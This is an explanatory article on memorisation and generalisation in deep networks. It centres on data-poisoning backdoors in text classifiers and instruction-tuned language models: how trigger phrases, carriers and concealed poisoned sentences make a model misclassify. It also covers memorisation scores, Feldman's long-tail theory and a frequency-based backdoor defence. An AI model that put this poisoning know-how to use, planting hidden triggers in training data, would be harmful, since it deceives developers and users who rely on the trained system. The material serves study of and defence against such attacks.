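# Memorisation and generalisation in deep networks: how a repeated rare association can spread to a wider class

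## Rare associations, repetition and backdoors

A neural network trained on labelled examples can learn an association that occurs in only a small fraction of its training data, and then apply it to new inputs. Security researchers cause this deliberately. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 sentences to a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". Each added sentence was plainly negative and contained the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die" (one called the film "a big fat waste of time"), but was labelled "positive". The researchers used the combined data to train a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts text by whether its tone is favourable, and tested it on 100 new negative sentences containing the title. It classified all 100 as positive.

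The same thing happened with two other phrases, "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor", even though the second is an insult and should lead to the opposite verdict. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The 50 sentences made up about one in 1,350 of the collection's 67,439 entries, but most of those entries are fragments of longer sentences. Among whole sentences, the share is closer to one in 140.

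Each training example is a sentence paired with a label, which is the answer the network should give. During training, a procedure runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) to reduce the error. One run through all the examples is a training pass, or epoch. Training usually takes several passes and sometimes hundreds.

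The aim of training a network is generalisation, meaning right answers on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. Researchers estimate it by holding back some examples as a test set. A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new inputs than on the old ones. The James Bond classifier only partly fits this definition. It learned an accidental association, but its score on held-back sentences barely changed because such a phrase almost never appears in an ordinary test set. The false rule also generalised perfectly to the sentences that did contain the phrase.

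A network with a hidden rule of this kind has a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described an early form of the idea in *BadNets*. A backdoored network performs well on most inputs, including those that its user holds back for testing, but gives wrong answers on inputs with some property that the attacker chose. Their street-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note.

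The cue is called the trigger, and the label or behaviour that the attacker wants from it is the target label. The carrier is the ordinary input to which the attacker adds the trigger, such as the photograph of a stop sign or the sentence from a bad review. A poisoned example combines a carrier, a trigger and the target label. The 50 James Bond sentences were 50 different carriers with one trigger. Fifty exact duplicates of a single poisoned example would do much less to single out the title as the part of the sentence that goes with the label.

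Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, got a similar result with an older type of network that reads text word by word. They inserted trigger sentences, such as "I watched this 3D movie", at random points in negative film reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. With 50 poisoned reviews and a training set of 10,000, the network classified between 58% and 78% of new negative reviews containing the trigger as positive, and longer trigger sentences worked better. With 200 poisoned reviews, it classified 97% to 98% as positive. These percentages measure seen-trigger success, the share of new carriers on which a trigger from training produces the target behaviour.

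### Three kinds of spread

People who say that an association "spread" can mean quite different things by it, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The experiments above measured spread to new carriers, meaning sentences or photographs that contained the same trigger but were not in the training set. A backdoor requires this spread by definition. If the James Bond rule had worked only on the 50 sentences that Wallace and colleagues wrote, the network would have memorised 50 mistakes without acquiring a backdoor. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes this requirement in its description of backdoor poisoning, in which the classifier comes to associate the trigger with the target class and then misclassifies any image that contains the trigger.

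Whether a backdoor also responds to new triggers is a separate question, such as whether the title of an earlier Bond film, or of any spy film, would also make the model classify a bad review as good. Unseen-trigger success is the share of new carriers on which triggers absent from training produce the target behaviour. A backdoor can work every time on its trained trigger and still have an unseen-trigger success of zero. An attacker might well prefer that, since people are more likely to find a backdoor by accident if many similar triggers work. The 100% figure for James Bond doesn't measure unseen-trigger success, because the test sentences all contained the exact phrase from training.

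A trigger spreads to new behaviours if it comes to produce conduct that no poisoned example displayed. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They worked with language models that carry out tasks described in plain words, and used ten training datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments. They put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples with the trigger "James Bond" into five of these datasets. They then tested the models on 13 classification tasks that were not in the training data, including the detection of hate speech and of attacks on people's identity. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of the negative inputs that mentioned James Bond. The trigger's effect therefore spread to new tasks, but the behaviour, giving the favourable answer, was the same as in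 the poisoned examples.

Gu and colleagues had seen a related effect in images. After they retrained their backdoored classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones, its accuracy still dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present. There too, the trigger's effect carried over to a new task, as a general rise in errors.

### The explanation in steps

Two bodies of work on how networks learn, taken together, suggest why a few dozen sentences in a large collection could have such an effect. The explanation has three premises.

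1. Networks fit rare examples, even mislabelled ones.
2. An association that recurs across examples becomes a shared pattern, and networks learn shared patterns early and firmly.
3. Fitting some inputs shifts a network's predictions on related inputs.

Therefore, repeated exposure to a rare association spreads it to a wider class of inputs.

The "wider class" in the conclusion can refer to any of the three kinds of spread, and the premises do not support them equally. The argument for new carriers rests almost entirely on premise 2, because if the network has learned that the title goes with "positive", a new sentence containing the title is just another case. The argument for new triggers also needs premise 3 and an account of which inputs count as related. The premises don't seem to support spread to new behaviours at all, since they concern the range of inputs that get a certain output,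 not outputs that were never in training.

Premise 1 has the strongest evidence, and most of the modern debate about it goes back to one experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. Their later version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), gives the example of a picture of a dog relabelled "airplane". The pictures then contain no information about the labels, so a network can learn the labels only by memorising which one goes with each picture.

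With the same settings as before, a network of about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set, and training took only modestly longer. On new pictures it scored 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on new pictures. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

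This was hard to reconcile with the textbook view that a model generalises because it is too limited to fit noise, or because a penalty on complexity (regularisation) stops it from doing so. The same network had enough capacity to store the whole dataset, and whether it generalised depended on the labels. Turning off the usual regularisers lowered its accuracy on new pictures by only a few points. The result also left open whether networks trained on real data memorise in the same way. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the training data does so little harm.

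However, the random-label experiment supports only part of the argument about backdoors. The network fitted every random label but learned no rule that worked on new pictures. In another version, Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, which is closer to a poisoned dataset. The networks fitted all the training examples, right and wrong, and error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. Even in that version, the wrongly labelled examples had no cue in common, whereas a backdoor trigger is a cue that the poisoned examples share.

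Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, reported that networks learn simple shared patterns before they memorise noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a network has to memorise rare examples to do as well as possible on data made up of many small groups. Arpit and colleagues studied the capacity of networks, generalisation and robustness to inputs altered slightly to fool a trained network, while Feldman studied generalisation and privacy. Neither paper set out to explain backdoors, so applying their results to triggers is an extrapolation. It may well be a good one, but it needs its own evidence.

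According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), when the other training examples give no clue to an example's label, a network can fit that label only by memorising it. This describes a single poisoned sentence well, but not one of 50, because the other 49 predict its label. Somewhere between one poisoned example and 50, the explanation changes from memorising to learning a pattern, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Loose use of the word "memorization" makes this difference easy to miss. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain that many papers use it as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting", and they reserve it for learning details specific to particular examples.

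How 50 examples add up to a pattern is easiest to follow in a much simpler model than a neural network. Wan and colleagues use one to design their poisoned examples. Suppose that a classifier gives each phrase i a weight wᵢ, multiplies it by the number of times xᵢ that the phrase occurs, and adds everything up to a score s. A high score means "positive". If an example has the label "positive", the slope of the training error with respect to the trigger's weight w_T is

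∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ)

and training moves the weight against this slope, so upwards. When the carrier is strongly negative, say s = −4, the fraction for a single occurrence of the trigger is about 0.98. When the model already leans the other way, at s = +4, it is about 0.02. A negative sentence with the wrong label therefore pushes very hard on the trigger, and the push dies away once the rule works.

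The carrier's words get the same push, so "waste" moves towards "positive" along with "James Bond". Many honest reviews in the clean data push "waste" back, but nothing pushes back a phrase that never occurs there. Fifty carriers with different wording all push the one phrase they share. In this toy model, the association forms more easily when the phrase is rare outside the poisoned examples. A deep network has no single weight for a phrase, so the calculation only illustrates premise 2, but NIST cites a result consistent with it: without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

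The word "early" in premise 2 is more doubtful. Wallace and colleagues followed the James Bond attack through training and found that its success rose gradually, while accuracy on ordinary sentences rose much faster and then levelled off. They suggest stopping training early as a partial defense. This evidence comes from one trigger in one model, which had already learned a great deal about language before the experiment began. Still, the model learned the poisoned rule well after the ordinary ones, even though 50 examples shared it, so recurrence alone does not guarantee that a model will learn a rule early.

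Premise 3 is the one that people most often leave unstated. Feldman states it as an assumption, which he calls coupling, that the prediction on one member of a group of similar inputs tends to correlate with the predictions on the rest. It is not obvious what makes inputs "related" in a trained network, as the main experiment of Wallace and colleagues shows. Their 50 sentences that named James Bond were only a benchmark. They wanted poison that nobody could find by searching for the phrase, so they used an automatic search to replace words in the poisoned sentences until no part of the title was left. The results read like "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time". Fifty of these, labelled positive, still made the classifier misjudge 49% of new negative sentences about James Bond.

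So training on some inputs can shift predictions on others that do not share the key words. But the search had selected the sentences for that effect, so they are poor evidence that an association spreads to similar phrases without deliberate selection. Also, when Wallace and colleagues plotted the internal representations of a classifier trained without the poison, many of the poisoned sentences lay farther from the James Bond test sentences than ordinary training examples did.

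## What counts as memorising an example

Researchers define "memorised" in several ways, and whether a backdoor counts depends on the definition. The James Bond classifier memorised its poisoned sentences if memorising means fitting the training labels, but it probably memorised none of them if memorising means that the classifier would not give a sentence its training label without having trained on that particular sentence.

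### A score for one label

Feldman defines memorisation for one labelled example at a time. Let S be a training set of n examples, (xᵢ, yᵢ) the i-th input with its label, and A the training procedure. Training involves chance, since the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so A produces a random model h. The memorisation score is a difference between two probabilities:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

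The first term measures how well the model fits the example, and the second how well the rest of the data predicts it. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A typical cat photograph in a dataset full of cats scores near zero, because the network would label it correctly without training on it. An example the network fails to fit also scores near zero. The score concerns only the label, so a high value doesn't mean that anyone could recover the photograph from the network.

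The definition implies that a network's error on a training example equals its error when trained without that example, minus the example's memorisation score. So if a label can't be predicted from the other examples, the network can fit it only by memorising it.

Feldman's Lemma 4.2 connects the score to ordinary measures of accuracy. Suppose that all n examples are independent draws from one source. Averaged over the examples, the first term is the accuracy on the training set. In the second term, each missing example is new to a model that trained on the other n − 1, so the average is the accuracy on new data after training on n − 1 examples. In expectation, therefore:

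average score = test error with n − 1 examples − training error with n examples

(Feldman's paper prints the two errors in the opposite order, which would make the average negative, but the definition gives the order above.) Adding or removing one example typically changes the test error by less than 1/n, so the average score is practically the gap between training and test accuracy.

In the random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, the network fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. If those runs were typical, the average score equals the network's error on new pictures, which was about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

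Some earlier work defined memorisation as this gap. In *SoK*, a review of the competing definitions, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) object that the gap is an average, so it can't identify the examples responsible. An average of 0.14 could mean that every example scores 0.14, or that 14% of them score 1 and the rest score 0. They also reject equating memorisation with overfitting, because memorisation usually starts before performance on new data begins to fall, and memorising particular examples can improve that performance.

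### Noise, recitation and missing documents

Arpit and colleagues deliberately did not define memorisation formally, and treated it as whatever networks do when they train on noise. In their experiments, noise meant either real pictures with random labels or random pixels in place of pictures. This description applies to a whole training run, so for single examples they used a proxy, which was how much a small change to the example would affect the network's later training error. Only some examples had a large effect when the data were real images of digits, but nearly all did when the data were random.

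Training on random labels isn't pure memorising. Some pictures were still consistently easier to fit than others, which Arpit and colleagues took as a sign that the network made some use of shared patterns. Learning a backdoor is also hard to describe as memorising, because the trigger predicts a poisoned example's label.

Language models need other definitions because they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, which leaves no separate label to remove. The strictest common definition is verbatim memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models learn facts, tests for it by giving the model the first part of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. Models very often learn a fact or a style without reciting any document that contains it. A language model could likewise learn a trigger rule without being able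 to recite any of the poisoned sentences.

"Exact memorisation" is one of the looser definitions. It counts a passage as memorised if the model's top guess for the next token is correct, which Wei and colleagues point out is just accuracy on the training data. They also list k-eidetic memorisation, which covers strings that a user can extract from the model and that appear in at most k training examples. The limit k separates a private phone number from a postcode that appears on thousands of pages.

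Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, dealt with the same problem by adapting Feldman's score. For a document x, they replace the probability of the right label with the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models that trained with x − average accuracy on x of models that trained without x

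Retraining a model once for every document would be impractical, so the researchers trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each on a random quarter of the collection's roughly 2.1 million documents. Every document was in the training data of some models but not others, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the collection.

A press notice in capital letters scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. A news story about a suspended student scored 0.28. Reports on stock options, which followed a template and had many near copies in the data, scored about 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

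*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this counterfactual definition and counts a sequence as memorised only if the difference is large. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter criterion, contextual memorisation, which requires a model to recall a string better than the best recall possible from learning the language alone. A string's contextual score is never higher than its counterfactual score.

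### One poisoned example among a hundred

A backdoor is a hard case for any score computed by removing one example at a time. The percentages in this table are invented. They give the chance that the network assigns an example its training label.

| Example | Full training set | Without this example | Without its whole group | Leave-one-out score | Leave-group-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
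| A lone mislabelled photograph | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One of 100 poisoned examples | 95% | 95% | 2% | about 0 | 0.93 |

By Feldman's score, the network memorised the lone photograph and none of the poisoned examples. Yet it gives the target label on the poisoned inputs only because of the 100 examples. A score for a group G of training examples captures this:

mem(A, S, G) = average over i in G of (Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without G])

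With one example in the group, this leave-group-out score is simply Feldman's score.

The near-zero score in the second row has a simple cause. Once a poisoned example is out of the training set, it is just a new carrier with the trigger on it. The second term of its score is therefore the seen-trigger success of a network trained with the other 99. If the carriers all come from the same source, Lemma 4.2 applies to the poisoned examples on their own:

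average score of a poisoned example = accuracy on the poisoned examples in training − seen-trigger success with one fewer

The better a backdoor works on new carriers, the lower the score of each example behind it. In Dai and Chen's film-review experiments, the association grew stronger as the number of poisoned reviews rose from 50 to 200. If the network fitted all its poisoned reviews, which is a likely assumption, its success rates on new reviews imply that the average score fell from between 0.22 and 0.42 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

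The effect that is missing from the individual scores has to turn up somewhere. Write f(k) for the success rate with k poisoned examples left. Then

f(100) − f(0) = [f(100) − f(99)] + [f(99) − f(98)] + … + [f(1) − f(0)]

In the invented case, the left side is 0.93 and the first bracket is about zero, so later removals must matter more. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of methods for tracing predictions back to training data, describes this as a common pattern in which each deletion from a group of similar examples tends to have a larger effect as more of the group is removed.

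Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, showed that any single training example mattered little to a working backdoor attack. They poisoned the CIFAR10 photographs, trained networks on random subsets of the data, and recorded how strongly each network favoured the wrong label on a poisoned test picture. Removing up to half the training data at random made no difference. The amount of data affected the attack only in smaller subsets, somewhere between 10% and 50% of the whole. Their test input was a new picture, so this measurement isn't a memorisation score in Feldman's sense.

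Their remedy is to average the effect of adding an example over subsets of many sizes. If every size is equally likely, this average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. The shares must add up to the total, so in the invented case each poisoned example would get 0.93/100, still only about 0.009, if the clean examples contribute nothing.

Whether insensitivity to copies is a fault depends on the purpose. Usynin and colleagues report that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues prefer leave-one-out scores for this insensitivity, because they want to find rare data and filter out common phrases. That makes sense for privacy, but it means that a search for memorised examples will miss a successful backdoor attack.

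The leave-group-out score is also difficult to use in practice, because somebody must choose the group. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ ways to pick 100 examples out of 10,000, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't try them all. The survey of influence methods found very little systematic work on the influence of groups, and named poisoning attacks as one area where better estimates would be immediately useful.

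### Memorising the trigger instead of the example

One way to choose the group is to take all the examples that share a feature. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, propose that a backdoor in a text classifier is memorisation of an element and not of a sample. An element can be a word, a phrase, a clause, a sentence structure or a writing style. A model M has β-memorisation of a trigger element e with target label y_t if

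Pr[M(x ⊕ e) = y_t] ≥ β

for inputs x that don't contain e and that the model does not already label y_t. The sign ⊕ stands for adding the element, either by inserting words or by rewriting the sentence in the given structure or style.

This is in effect seen-trigger success with a minimum threshold. Unlike Feldman's score, it uses only the finished model, so it can't establish which training examples caused the response or whether the response is a mistake. Adding a word like "dreadful" to almost any favourable review might make an honestly trained classifier label it negative, and that would also satisfy the definition.

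Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their detector on a dataset of offensive posts. It found the planted nonsense word "tq", but it also flagged three common insults that honest labelling had tied to the label "offensive". Over ten runs on that dataset, only 26.3% of the words it flagged were planted triggers. Wang and colleagues call the insults natural backdoors, which is reasonable, but most people would say the classifier had learned what the words mean.

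Their causal claim is that repetition of elements produces this kind of memorisation. They define the duplication frequency of an element as the number of examples that contain it, N_e, divided by the size of the dataset. Their theorem then bounds the error on new inputs with the trigger. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new triggered inputs < error on the poisoned training examples + √[(ln d + ln(1/δ)) / (2N_e)]

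where d is the number of different models that training could produce. The last term shrinks as N_e grows. But this is a ceiling on the error and not a prediction of it, and for a real network the ceiling is absurdly high. A network with 100 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 3.2 billion possible settings. With 100 poisoned examples the last term comes to about 3,300, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem doesn't show that repetition is necessary either, since a ceiling is compatible with a low error at any N_e.

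Wang and colleagues poisoned SST-2, a set of 6,920 film-review sentences, and trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify them. They tried the word "tq" and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" as triggers. With 1 to 25 poisoned examples, both attacks succeeded less than 50% of the time, and success rose with the number of examples. In a separate test with a word trigger, the success rate was 89.47% when 0.85% of the training examples (about 59 sentences) were poisoned, 95.04% at 1% and 100% at 5%. The result at 0.85% is hard to reconcile with their statement that attacks below 1% have low success, which they partly relied on to choose the settings of their defence.

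In these experiments, "duplication" means the number of poisoned examples. Every extra copy of the trigger also added a new carrier and another wrong label, so the results can't separate the effect of the shared trigger from the effect of more poisoned examples. A cleaner test would hold the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary how many of them share a trigger. The paper includes only a related remark that attacks using a different trigger for every input have low success unless the attacker also controls the training process.

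Some evidence contradicts the strong claim that a successful backdoor needs duplicated trigger elements. In the main experiment of Wallace and colleagues, the film title worked as a trigger about half the time, although no poisoned sentence contained any part of it. The attack was stronger when the poisoned sentences contained the title, so repeating the trigger clearly helps.

The defence that Wang and colleagues built on this idea gives better evidence about groups. It first lists elements that occur in more than 0.5% of the training examples, which in SST-2 reduced 15,104 words to 368 candidates. It then adds each candidate to examples that lack it. If at least 85% of them switch to a single label, it deletes every training example that contains the candidate, and it finally trains a new model on the rest. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, average attack success fell from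 93.41% to 11.20%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than one percentage point. This amounts to a leave-group-out experiment on new carriers, with a difference of about 0.82. The examples that shared an element were together responsible for most of the backdoor, whatever their individual scores.

### Whether memorised and generalised exclude each other

For one label and one training set, a high score does rule out generalisation from the other examples to this one, because the second term of Feldman's score measures it. The score does not measure how the memorised example affects predictions on other inputs. Usynin and colleagues describe a second quantity that does, cross-influence, which is the same subtraction with the prediction on a test example j in place of the prediction on example i. A photograph of an unusual bird can score high on both, since the network needs it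 to get its own label right and then also recognises similar birds. A mislabelled photograph may have a high memorisation score and not help with any other input, but the two photographs look the same during training.

Usynin and colleagues suggest that the distinction between memorising and generalising may be moot. Their example is the nearest-neighbour method, which stores all its training examples and labels a new input by looking up the most similar ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes work in which models piece together a memorised text from many partly overlapping passages. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites a finding that verbatim recall builds on a model's general ability with language. Both surveys and new experiments thus treat memorising and generalising as occurring together, though *Beyond the Black Box* still names telling them apart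 as the ultimate goal.

A trigger rule is a clear case of both memorisation and generalisation, because the network learns it entirely from planted data but applies it to carriers that were not in that data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between episodic memory, which holds particular events, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. They would like language models to have semantic memory without episodic memory. By that distinction, a mature backdoor is closer to semantic memory, since the rule no longer depends on any one poisoned sentence.

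The backdoor also has the same profile as a true fact. If 100 documents state that a town lies on a certain river, removing one changes nothing, removing all of them may erase the fact, and the model can use the fact in sentences that none of the documents contain. No combination of these scores separates the fact from the backdoor, so telling them apart requires someone who knows which labels are right.

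Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, find the same difficulty across research on memorisation. They separate rare classes, unusual but valid examples within a class, and noise such as wrong labels, and criticise current work for failing to distinguish the last two. They want networks to keep the unusual examples and suppress the noise. Poisoned examples have wrong labels, like noise, but they are also consistent with one another, like a small, valid subpopulation, so there is no obvious reason why a network that learns well from small groups would fail to learn from them.

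## Feldman's argument that rare examples must be memorised

Feldman proposed his theory to explain why networks fit training labels that look useless. In the theory, a class of natural data contains many subpopulations, groups of inputs that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination of species and view is a subpopulation. A few subpopulations are common and most are rare, but the rare ones together make up a sizeable share of the data, known as the long tail. A training set therefore contains many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation.

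A network can often fit a singleton only by memorising it, and whether that helps depends on how often the subpopulation will come up again. With n training examples, a subpopulation that makes up 1/n of the data has a fair chance of appearing exactly once, and it will also account for about 1/n of new inputs. A subpopulation a thousand times rarer will hardly ever appear again. Both kinds of singleton look the same in the training set, so a network that doesn't memorise the useless ones also loses the useful ones.

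### A model with unknown frequencies

Feldman makes the argument exact by shrinking each subpopulation to a single point, giving N points in total. The learning algorithm doesn't know how frequent each point is. At most it has a prior, which is a list of possible frequencies. Each point gets a random frequency from this list, and the N frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The labels are drawn at random separately. In the most important case, they follow no pattern that the algorithm can find, so it can't infer one point's label from the labels of others. The algorithm receives n examples, each consisting of a point drawn according to the frequencies and its correct label, and then has to label new points from the same source.

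Suppose that a point occurs l times among the n examples. Given that count, its expected frequency is

τ_l = E[α^(l+1) (1 − α)^(n−l)] / E[α^l (1 − α)^(n−l)]

where α is a possible frequency and E is the average over the rescaled prior. The factor α^l (1 − α)^(n−l) measures how probable l sightings are for a point of frequency α. So τ_l is an average of the possible frequencies, with more weight on those that explain the count better.

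Theorem 2.3 puts a price on every training point that an algorithm mislabels. For any learning algorithm,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + Σ τ_l × (number of points seen l times that the algorithm mislabels)

with the sum running over l from 1 to n.

In the proof, an algorithm's expected error is a sum over all N points of the chance of mislabelling each point times its expected frequency. Frequencies and labels are drawn independently, so a point's expected frequency depends only on how many times it occurred in training, not on the training labels. The terms for points that occurred in training therefore add up to exactly the sum in the theorem, and the remaining terms are for unseen points. The best algorithm makes the sum over training points zero by giving each one its observed label, and it chooses the most probable label for each unseen point. No algorithm can do better on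 the unseen points, so an algorithm's excess error is at least its sum over the training points.

The bound holds for every individual training set, not only on average. The best algorithm can be run without knowing the prior, because it fits every training example when the labels are correct, whatever the frequencies are.

### One sighting and two sightings

One of Feldman's examples can be worked through with n = 1,000 examples. Half the data comes from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/1,000 each, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/1,000,000 each. The figures below ignore the rescaling.

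| Times seen in training | Subpopulations of frequency 1/1,000 | Subpopulations of frequency 1/1,000,000 | Chance that such a subpopulation is of the commoner kind | Expected frequency, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 184 | 499,500 | 0.04% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 184 | 500 | 27% | 270 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.25 | 99.7% | 997 |

A singleton thus has only a 27% probability of being worth learning. But memorising does no harm in this model, and refusing to memorise adds substantial error. If there are two classes and the labels are coin tosses, an algorithm that guesses on all 684 singletons gets 342 of them wrong. Each mistake adds 270 per million to the error rate, for a total of 9.2 percentage points. Feldman puts the loss at over 13% for an algorithm that fits only half its examples, which matches 500 mislabelled singletons at 270 per million each.

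An algorithm given the subpopulation frequencies could ignore the 500 singletons from the rarer subpopulations and lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Memorising them is necessary only because they can't be distinguished from the other singletons. Standard methods for deciding how closely to fit the data rely on an upper bound on the gap between training and test error. That bound must hold even if every singleton comes from the rarest subpopulations, where fitting them gains nothing, so these methods would lead to fitting no singletons here.

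The last row of the table matters most for backdoors. A one-in-a-million subpopulation almost never occurs twice in 1,000 draws, so a subpopulation seen twice is almost certainly more common than that. In unpoisoned data, repetition is therefore strong evidence that a subpopulation will return, and mislabelling a point seen twice adds nearly four times as much expected error as mislabelling a point seen once.

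### When the cost is large and when it vanishes

The jump from 27% to 99.7% is so steep because the example has no frequencies in between. Real data are closer to a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. For 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that each singleton an algorithm gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so guessing on every singleton adds about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9) to an unavoidable error of 15%. With two classes, it adds 4 points to an unavoidable error of 8.5%.

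The same formula gives about 1.1/n for a point seen twice and 49/n for one seen 50 times. The evidence from repetition builds up more gradually than in the table, but a point seen 50 times is still about a hundred times as important as one seen only once.

Almost all of the extra error from not memorising comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. By Lemma 2.6, τ_1 is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data in subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. Lemma 2.7 gives an upper bound on τ_1 when there is a gap in the frequencies around 1/n. Let θ be at most 1/(2n), let β be the share of the data in subpopulations rarer than θ, and let t = ln(1/(θβ)) + 2. If no subpopulation has a frequency between θ and t/n, then τ_1 ≤ 2θ.

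Suppose we replace the 500 more common subpopulations in the table with 25 that each make up 2% of the data. About 500 of the 1,000 examples are still singletons. But a subpopulation of 2% appears about 20 times and almost never just once, so all the singletons now come from one-in-a-million subpopulations. An algorithm could leave them all unfitted and lose about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. So even a large number of singletons doesn't make memorisation necessary unless some of them come from subpopulations that are rare but not too rare.

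The theory also predicts which groups lose the most accuracy when a training method limits memorisation. Feldman considers methods that keep every memorisation score at or below 0.5. With ten classes, 5,000 Zipf-distributed subpopulations and 50,000 examples, this limit lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. With only 10,000 examples, it lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points. If a dataset combined 50,000 examples from one group of people with 10,000 from another, and each group had this subpopulation structure, the limit would reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

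Differential privacy limits memorisation by guaranteeing that no single example can change the result of training by much. Networks trained with it are less accurate than those trained without it. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, and 82.7% against 92.8% on photographs of house numbers. The gap is consistent with his theory, though he expects better methods to close some of it.

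### Wrong labels

Theorem 2.4 allows some labels to be wrong. The price of mislabelling a singleton is then τ_1 times a confidence factor:

conf = max{0, Pr[the observed label is right] − Pr[the most probable other label is right]}

Both probabilities take the rest of the training data into account. (Feldman's equation 5 prints "min" instead of "max". The factor could then never be positive and the theorem would be empty, so he must have meant "max".)

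Suppose that 20% of the labels, chosen at random, are replaced with labels drawn evenly from all the classes, and that the other examples give no information about a singleton's label. The factor is then 0.8, and each unfitted singleton raises the expected error by 0.8 τ_1. The best algorithm still fits every singleton, even though a fair number of the labels are wrong, because it cannot identify the wrong ones.

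Feldman notes, however, that memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful when the example has many correctly labelled neighbours. If an ordinary picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and the training set has hundreds of similar cats, a network can learn the right label from the others. Networks fit such wrong labels anyway, as the random-label experiments showed. His explanation is that standard datasets contain few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples, and that people have in effect tuned their training methods to memorise aggressively. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the history of the field and does not follow from the theorem.

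### Tests on photographs

The theory rests on a prior that nobody can observe, so Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory's predictions in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. If the theory is right, memorised examples should together improve test accuracy, and many should each help with a few particular test examples from the same subpopulation.

Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation scores by training networks on random subsets of the data, as Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues later did for documents. Each subset held 70% of the examples. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. They used the same networks to compute a cross-influence score for each pair of a training example and a test example. Because the subsets were 30% smaller than the full training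 sets, the scores probably make examples look a little more isolated than they are.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised set included mislabelled and ambiguous pictures as well as useful ones, and about a third of the random set was also memorised, both of which would tend to narrow the gap.

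The pairs are more direct evidence. Feldman and Zhang paired training examples with test examples from the same class, selecting pairs in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test example by at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test examples involved | Share of the test set | Test examples that depended on only one training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
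| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
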